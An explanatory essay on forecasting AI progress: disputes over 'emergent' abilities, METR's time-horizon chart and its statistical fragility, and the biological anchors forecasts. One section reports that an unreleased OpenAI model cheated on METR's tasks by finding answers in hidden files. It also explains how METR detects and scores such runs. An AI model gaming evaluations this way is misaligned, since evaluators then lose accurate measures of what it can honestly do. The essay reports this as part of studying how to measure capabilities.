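In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has organised itself so that it can be described in a new, simpler way. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of a fluid. Fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. The physicist Philip Anderson made the idea famous in his 1972 essay "More Is Different". This kind of emergence need not be abrupt, and it helps forecasters. For example, an economist can say something about the next recession from unemployment and interest rates without following every worker.

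Wei and colleagues also cited Anderson but defined emergence more narrowly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. This narrower sense has spread widely. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, covers around 100 papers, and Krakauer and colleagues report that most of them equate emergence with sudden appearance.

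### The claim of 2022

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples from published results. In one, a test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. In another, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, while some models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

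One example is the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the major redesign they had suggested, so they had been wrong to infer from GPT-3's scores that greater size would not help.

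Wei and colleagues noted that the size at which an ability appears can vary between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters performed better than chance while older models with 137 billion and 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. They also warned that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities, which is one reason the dispute matters outside computer science.

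### The same outputs under two scores

In 2023 three Stanford computer scientists offered another explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. A sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each of L steps right with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

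whole-task success ≈ p^L

For a task with ten steps, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 70% to 80% adds about 8 percentage points to whole-task success, and raising it from 80% to 90% adds about 24. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a late surge in whole-task success.

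The formula also makes the gains in the addition example look less sudden. If every answer had three independent digits, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. The gain from 8% to 80% also took a 13-fold increase in model size, compared with a roughly twofold increase for the gain from 1% to 8%.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 60% of steps right completes about 0.6% of ten-step tasks, so on a test of 100 tasks it will score zero more often than not.

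Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They scored the same outputs by exact match and by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. As model size increased, performance rose abruptly under exact match and smoothly under edit distance. When the researchers added test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match.

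They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that Wei had listed as emergent appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, neither of which gives partial credit. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two scores, since common scores would appear often in any list. The arithmetic experiment is better evidence because only the scoring changed.

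The 2023 paper reached a more modest conclusion than its title suggests. It concluded that some claimed emergent abilities were probably artifacts of the analysis, but it explicitly left open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

People often care only whether the whole answer is right. An accountant can't use a total with four of its five digits right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is also about what a score means for mastery of the task. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best score depends on human preferences. But a forecaster who cares only about correct totals should still track accuracy on individual digits. For example, if accuracy per step has risen from 70% to 80% and a forecaster expects 90% next, they can forecast that success on ten-step tasks will rise from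 11% to 35%.

To make that forecast, she has to know how accuracy per step will grow, and a smooth curve drawn afterwards doesn't show that anyone knew it beforehand. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models gave the right answers steadily higher probability as model size increased, while their scores stayed near chance. They could not predict from this the scale at which the scores would rise sharply.

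Researchers can also choose the score after seeing the results. Schaeffer and colleagues warned that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 families of models, some jumps would appear by chance. A researcher who searches those 40 scores for a smooth curve could also find one by chance.

Some thresholds may be real under any reasonable score. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve unless it has enough layers. The threshold is sharp, but a developer who understood the task could work it out in advance, so an ability that appears suddenly can still be predictable.

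Chance in training can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. On an addition task, the models fell into separate clusters even under a continuous score. Suppose 20% of training runs succeed at one model size and 80% at the next. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 64% chance that the smaller one fails and the larger one succeeds, which the developer will probably call a sudden jump. The best forecast for a single run would be a probability, as it is for early draws from a Pólya urn.

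A language model can learn particular skills abruptly even though its training loss changes smoothly. If it learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly but at a different moment, their total will rise smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites this explanation and adds its own experimental evidence. Altering a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, brought out abilities before they arose naturally.

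### Abilities and the training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) suggested that researchers should plot abilities against training loss instead of model size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can be as capable as a larger one trained on less. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

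On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), the models performed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 11%. Du and colleagues found that performance improved gradually below 2.2, where others had described a sudden jump.

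For the exam questions, the bend remained under two graded scores. One was the probability given to the correct answer, and the other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors on all the options. Giving 25% to each of four options scores 0.75. Before the loss fell to 2.2, the models' Brier scores improved but never beat 0.75.

A model's Brier score can improve without the model knowing any more answers. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random and gives it 70%, with 10% for each of the others. Its expected score is 1.02. If it learns only to spread its probability evenly, its score improves to 0.75, although it still knows none of the answers. This weakens one of the tests from 2023, in which jumps in another family of models disappeared under the Brier score. The smooth Brier curve may partly reflect better hedging.

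A forecaster can use a loss threshold only if they know its value. Suppose the loss can never fall below 1.5, and each tenfold increase in size cuts the part above 1.5 by 30%. If a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.5, one with 10 billion will have 2.2 and one with 100 billion will have 1.99. A forecaster who knows that exam questions have a threshold of 2.2 can predict that performance will start to improve at 10 billion parameters. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models that crossed it. No such measurement exists for an ability that no model has yet, and they did not claim that larger models would reveal new thresholds. A developer also cannot assume that 2.2 applies to a different collection of text, because losses from different collections are not comparable.

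### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on 12 multiple-choice tests and found that forecasting is difficult largely because of the incorrect options in the questions. Schaeffer, who led the study, also co-wrote the 2023 paper.

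A language model gives some probability to every possible continuation of a text, but researchers scoring a multiple-choice question compare only the listed options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer 4% and three wrong answers 1% each. The right answer has 4/7 of the options' total, or 57%, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 8%, one wrong answer 12% and the other two 1% each. The right answer's probability has doubled, but its share of the total has fallen to 36%, and the larger model gets the question wrong.

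Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how strongly each question's score correlated with the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the logarithm of the right answer's raw probability. When they used that probability as a share of the total for all the answer options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and with accuracy the percentage was lower still. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation. The 2023 paper had described changes under such scores as "smooth, continuous, predictable", but the later work treats these qualities separately.

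Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because shifting probability from one wrong answer to another can change which answer is most probable. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question, but did not know whether this would work.

### Testing predictions on models that already exist

In a backtest, researchers hide a known result, predict it from earlier or smaller models, and measure the error. Several recent papers have tested predictions of task scores this way.

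- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how a model's scores will change later in its training. Its average error on 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, smaller than that of the usual S-shaped curves.
- *Signal and Noise* (2025) predicts the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks. Errors tended to be larger on tasks where the model's own score fluctuated near the end of training (a correlation of 0.65), so part of the error comes from a target that won't hold still.
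- *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicts how often a 12-billion-parameter model solves problems. The forecasts were useful when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of its training compute, and unreliable when they had less.

An average error as small as 2 points could hide a large error on one task, which is the kind of surprise that matters here. A method that is off by 1 point on 65 tasks and by 67 points on one still has an average error of 2 points.

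Researchers disagree about how often simple formulas describe language models' performance on tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that a straight line, after a suitable transformation, closely described the relation between loss and task performance in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple formula accurately described scores on several popular tests. Predicting scores directly from the training budget worked better than predicting the loss first and then the scores, because the two-step method compounds errors.

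Both findings can be right. Krajewski and colleagues trained their own models and, for their basic formula, kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed. Lourie and colleagues compared many different set-ups. A developer who controls the whole process has a better chance of forecasting than an outsider. Even so, Krajewski and colleagues' largest model had 17 billion parameters, a tenth as many as GPT-3.

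Released models are harder to forecast because developers train them further after the main training run, to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that this further training can change task scores substantially without any change in the computing power used for the main run. A forecast based on that computing power alone will miss the change.

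A successful backtest is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because researchers who know the answer can pick the formula that fits it. Preregistering the prediction would prevent this.

### What would justify the word

Krakauer and colleagues think the debate uses "emergence" too loosely, because a sudden or surprising improvement is not enough to show it. In their view, researchers would have to find a new, simpler organisation inside the network that produces the ability, and show that they can use it to explain or predict the model's behaviour without tracking individual parameters.

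They set a stricter standard for emergence in language models than in fluids because the order comes from a different source. Simple molecules produce a fluid's patterns by interacting with each other. A language model absorbs an enormous amount of structure from human writing, and training adjusts each of its parameters. A computer program that fails until somebody adds the last missing loop also improves abruptly, but nobody would call that improvement emergent.

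A model trained on moves in the board game Othello comes closer to the standard set by Krakauer and colleagues. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, although it had seen only lists of legal moves. Krakauer's group still withheld judgment because another study had described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves. The 2026 experiments on attention heads supply some of the causal evidence the group asks for, but finding which parts of a network matter is only a step towards a simpler account of how it works.

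Their definition would make the term's meaning consistent again with its use in the rest of science. It would not help much with forecasting, because an ability could arrive gradually or unexpectedly whether or not it met the definition.

More evidence could settle only part of the dispute over the addition test. Everyone accepts that one model got 8% of the sums right and a larger one got 80%. Researchers could find out whether anything inside the models changed abruptly between those sizes, and whether anyone could have forecast the 80%, by training models of more sizes, with several copies of each, and publishing predictions first. No experiment can decide whether to count correct digits or correct sums, because that depends on what the score is for. Whether the improvement is emergent depends on the definition. It qualifies under Wei and colleagues' definition if it couldn't be predicted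 from the smaller models' results, and under Krakauer and colleagues' only if someone finds the new organisation inside the network.

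## One chart of AI task length and its many extrapolations

Scores on ordinary AI tests are hard to extrapolate, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly and the next test uses a different scale. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead measures all models on one scale, the time a skilled person needs for the tasks a model can complete. Its chart of this "time horizon" shows rapid exponential growth, and many researchers and investors follow it. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a feature in The Indian Express, reports that some people credit the chart with holding up the global stock market.

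The line is easy to extend, but the date at which it reaches a given task length depends on choices that look minor, such as which year to start from.

### From task results to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, choosing which of four files is a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

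METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. If there is no usable human time, an expert estimates the length.

Each model then attempts each task several times. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure, the same all-or-nothing scoring that can make a model's arithmetic seem to improve suddenly. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

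probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the probability of success is 1/2. A model with a horizon of 1 hour and a β of 1 has an 80% chance of success on 15-minute tasks and a 20% chance on 4-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which on this scale means a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated that doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method does not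 force the growth to be exponential.

A 12-hour horizon means that an AI has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours. People often misread it as the time an AI can work alone, but the AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

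### How the starting year changes the trend

In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and published new doubling times. The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take, at each doubling time, to grow from 12 hours to 167 hours, a working month. That is a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | From 12 to 167 hours |
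|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | about 24 months |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | about 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold | about 11 months |

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Starting from that estimate, the horizon would reach a working month in early 2028, mid-2027 or January 2027, depending on which of the three rates is used. These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because any of the rates could change and the starting value is uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even at the fastest rate, reaching a working month would take about 15 months from 5 hours and 4 months from 66.

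A trend fitted over a long period is less affected by chance differences between models, but it responds more slowly if growth has sped up than one fitted to a few recent models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, so they put little confidence in the trend for those years. Their central estimate for when AI could do tasks that take a person a working month was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only the recent trend would have moved that estimate to 2027 or even late 2026. The interval left out future changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work, which they said accounted for most of their uncertainty.

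The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that task length had recently grown about tenfold a year but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the software industry, extends trends from 2019 and 2023 as far as 2,000 hours, a working year. Its uncertainty bands come from resampling the models, so they do not cover uncertainty about the tasks.

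The choice of tasks also changed the trend. On the new set of tasks, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

### Changing the statistical model

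In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve too shallow. For strong models, this overstated the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In a note on the correction, METR tried other reasonable choices. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was the most sensitive to them because it was closest to the length of the longest tasks. The hours in the first three rows below are worked back from METR's noise-corrected figures.

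| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon (12 hours before the change) |
|---|---|
| Give all models the same β | about 8.4 hours |
| Cap success at 99.5%, even on the easiest tasks | about 11.2 hours |
| Use a Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | about 11.2 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Count every task over 8 hours as 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
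| Correct for noise in the task lengths | about 7.6 hours |

METR also tried curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, a model in which repeated attempts at a task tend to succeed or fail together, least-squares fitting, and several methods that assume no particular formula. Switching between reasonable methods changed the 50% horizon estimate by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% estimate by about 2. The version with one β for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, which is a reason to take its 8.4-hour estimate seriously.

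The standard curve can give a model a shorter estimated horizon when it performs better. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimate would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which lengthens the estimated horizon, and there are too few very long tasks to pull the curve's far end down.

METR was least sure about the noise in task lengths. It estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. The tasks listed as longest therefore probably include many overestimates. To correct for this, METR added more noise, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. It could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%.

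METR still considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the few at a given length may happen to suit a particular model. Nearly all of the 40% drop when METR left out the public tasks came from a handful of machine-learning problems that Opus 4.6 was good at. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores were legitimate. Resampling the tasks often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, more than most of the changes in the table. METR's published intervals include this uncertainty, but not the effect of using a different kind of task.

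Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether equal steps on the chart represent equal progress. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models and compared it with the time the task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the exponential growth, but they warned that difficulty could level off again or rise steeply among tasks longer than any in the collection, the range that every extrapolation extends into.

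### Growth curves that agree about the past

Suppose a model's horizon starts at 22.5 minutes and two forecasters predict its growth. The first expects it to double every 5 months. The second expects the first doubling to take 6 months and each later one to take 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon | Months, constant doubling | Months, accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 5 | 6.0 |
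| 1.5 hours | 10 | 11.4 |
| 3 hours | 15 | 16.3 |
| 6 hours | 20 | 20.6 |
| 12 hours | 25 | 24.6 |
| 167 hours | 44 | 36 |
| 2,000 hours | 62 | 44 |

Up to 12 hours, the curves differ by at most about a fifth, and METR's errors for individual models are often a factor of two, so no realistic set of measurements in that range could tell the curves apart. Yet they reach a task length of one working year 18 months apart. The accelerating curve becomes infinite after 60 months, because each doubling takes so much less time than the last that the total time is finite. At that point the other curve is still at about 1,500 hours.

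An independent reanalysis posted online early in 2026 found the same problem in METR's data. It estimated the tasks' difficulty, the models' abilities and the growth in ability together, and allowed tasks that take humans the same time to differ in difficulty. It tried four kinds of growth: constant doubling, two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four had a Brier score of about 0.067 and scored almost equally on a measure of how well they would predict unseen results. But the curve that levels off almost never reached a task length of one working month. A forecaster who prefers one of the four is relying mostly on her prior.

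A METR researcher replied that the models since 2019 would probably favour constant doubling or a slight acceleration. The critic then added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. METR's case for an exponential rests on a March 2025 comparison, in which an exponential fitted the horizons better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because the horizons show no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons for fitting an exponential to past data, but they do not rule out a mild acceleration or a later slowdown.

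One argument for eventual acceleration is that an AI able to do anything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon, which constant doubling never reaches. In a note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors called the argument good but said there was little data on how the acceleration would go. He added that in one forecasting model, changing only the assumption about acceleration can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

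Some newer evidence of acceleration comes from a different measure, Anthropic's own index of test scores, and covers only that company. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The early-2026 reanalysis also concluded that METR's 80% horizons were very inaccurate. An 80% horizon can be the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or a random task of that length. Users usually need the second, which is shorter because unusually hard tasks pull down the success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gave 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

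METR's staff answered that their curve already comes close to the second definition, since they fit it to easy and hard tasks alike. The critic conceded that the description of their method had been wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that the critic had mistaken noise in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty, which would make horizons under the second definition too short. The exchange weakens the claim that METR's 80% figures are far too high, but it also shows that the data only loosely determine them.

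### Scoring runs in which the model cheated

A model can pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the answer in a hidden file. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model did this repeatedly in METR's tests. METR uses software and human reviewers to find such runs, then decides how to score them.

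The choice of how to score cheating can matter more than the uncertainty shown in METR's error bars. In June 2026 METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours, and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. For Opus 4.6, the top of the interval, which reflects the sampling of tasks and attempts, is 13 times the bottom.

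For example, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in 8, cheating in 8 and failing in 4. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With a β of 1, the corresponding horizons are about 11, 32 and 64 hours.

The right rule for scoring cheating depends on the question. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved honestly, but the model might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. Dropping the attempts assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the others. More attempts would not show which rule to use, because the error bars are calculated after a rule is chosen. The two higher figures also exceed 16 hours, and METR considers any measurement above that length unreliable with these tasks.

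### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those. No task takes longer than 30 hours. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed much longer tasks. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the 16-hour warning.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR compared the models with a small and biased sample of people. If those people had all been half as fast, every horizon would have been twice as long. But the line would have been no steeper, and the projected date for tasks that take a working month would have been one doubling time, or 3 to 6 months, earlier. METR's author argues similarly that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with length would have little effect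 on the doubling time. He accepts one exception, raised by a colleague. If METR systematically misjudged the long tasks, most of which nobody had completed under timed conditions, it may have misjudged how much growth sped up in 2025.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested much of this. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR leaves those attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger testers, which could also have changed the doubling time.

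### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score them. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of earlier work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. They also tested models on a small set of problems from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of an insider's work.

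METR agrees that a horizon for software does not carry over to other work. It found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success on a set of freelance programming jobs. METR's author said he could not explain this result.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that companies now have better evidence from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. With METR's formula and a β of 1, the October figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly 2 to 3 hours. That is far below the 12 hours METR estimated for a rival's model in February, so Naam is right about the level.

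The rate of growth is less clear. Under the same assumptions, the two increases imply a doubling about every four or five months, close to METR's trend since 2023. Naam instead looks at the 80% horizon from June to October and finds much slower growth than extending METR's chart would predict. The answer again depends on the time window and the success rate. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some progress.

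METR's author claims less for the chart than many of its readers do. He stands by the long-run slope, one doubling every six or seven months, and by the straight-line extension that reaches tasks of one working month around 2030, but not by the exact horizon of any particular model. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. This position is reasonable, although the extension to 2030 also assumes that the slope will last.

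METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The new task collection adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

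## How earlier forecasts of AI progress have fared

It is too early to judge forecasts that extend METR's chart to tasks that take a working month or year, but parts of older forecasts have already come true or failed. The best known of these older forecasts is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Cotra gave about even odds that AI would transform the world by the early 2050s. Many people who follow the field now think that date is about twenty years too late.

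### The biological anchors report

Cotra wanted to forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a Cold Takes summary for lay readers, defines this as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody could afford that much. Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

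Earlier forecasters had also compared computers with the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. These forecasters asked when computers would match the number of operations a brain performs each second, whereas Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a system of that size.

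Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, given the designs of the time. If it resembled existing neural networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The cost of training it was then

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

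The number of examples grows with the number of parameters. Cotra called the "seconds per example" the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long the model must act before it can learn whether it did well. (METR's time horizon is a different quantity.) Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, but learning to run a company might take years per example. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

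10¹⁵ examples would take 10³¹ FLOP if each lasted one second. A year has about 30 million seconds, so examples lasting months or years would raise the total to around 10³⁸. Her central estimates ranged between these two figures.

Three of Cotra's six anchors used short, medium and long horizons. A fourth assumed that a transformative model would have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The fifth assumed that training the model would take as much computation as one human brain performs while growing up, and the sixth assumed it would take as much as all animal brains performed during evolution. Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low, according to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

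To estimate when developers could afford such a training run, she projected growth in spending, the fall in the price of computation, and algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result with fewer FLOP. She also assumed that nobody would spend more than about 1% of the leading economy's annual output on one run. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

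In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but defended it as useful for setting limits, without relying on its central date.

### One growth rate and ten years

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compared the report's inputs with what had actually happened. He drew on a report card by John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and hardware prices, and so had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. They had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Their big mistake was to expect algorithmic progress of 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

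Their rates, multiplied together, implied that "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the higher rate. It compared training computation with time horizons within two families of models and estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year.

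Alexander put the gap between GPT-3 and the target at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing that gap takes 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly growth in computation | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Combined | Years needed | Arrival, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (expected) | 1.3-fold (expected) | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | about 2042 |
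| 3.6-fold (actual) | 1.3-fold (expected) | 4.7-fold | 17.9 | about 2038 |
| 2.8-fold (expected) | 3.0-fold (actual) | 8.3-fold | 13.0 | about 2033 |
| 3.6-fold (actual) | 3.0-fold (actual) | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | about 2032 |

Correcting only algorithmic progress makes the date more than eight years earlier, while correcting only the growth in computation makes it less than four years earlier. The first row gives 2042 instead of Cotra's 2052 mainly because the table holds growth constant, whereas she expected spending to slow as it neared her limit. The actual rates may slow too, which would make the date in the last row later.

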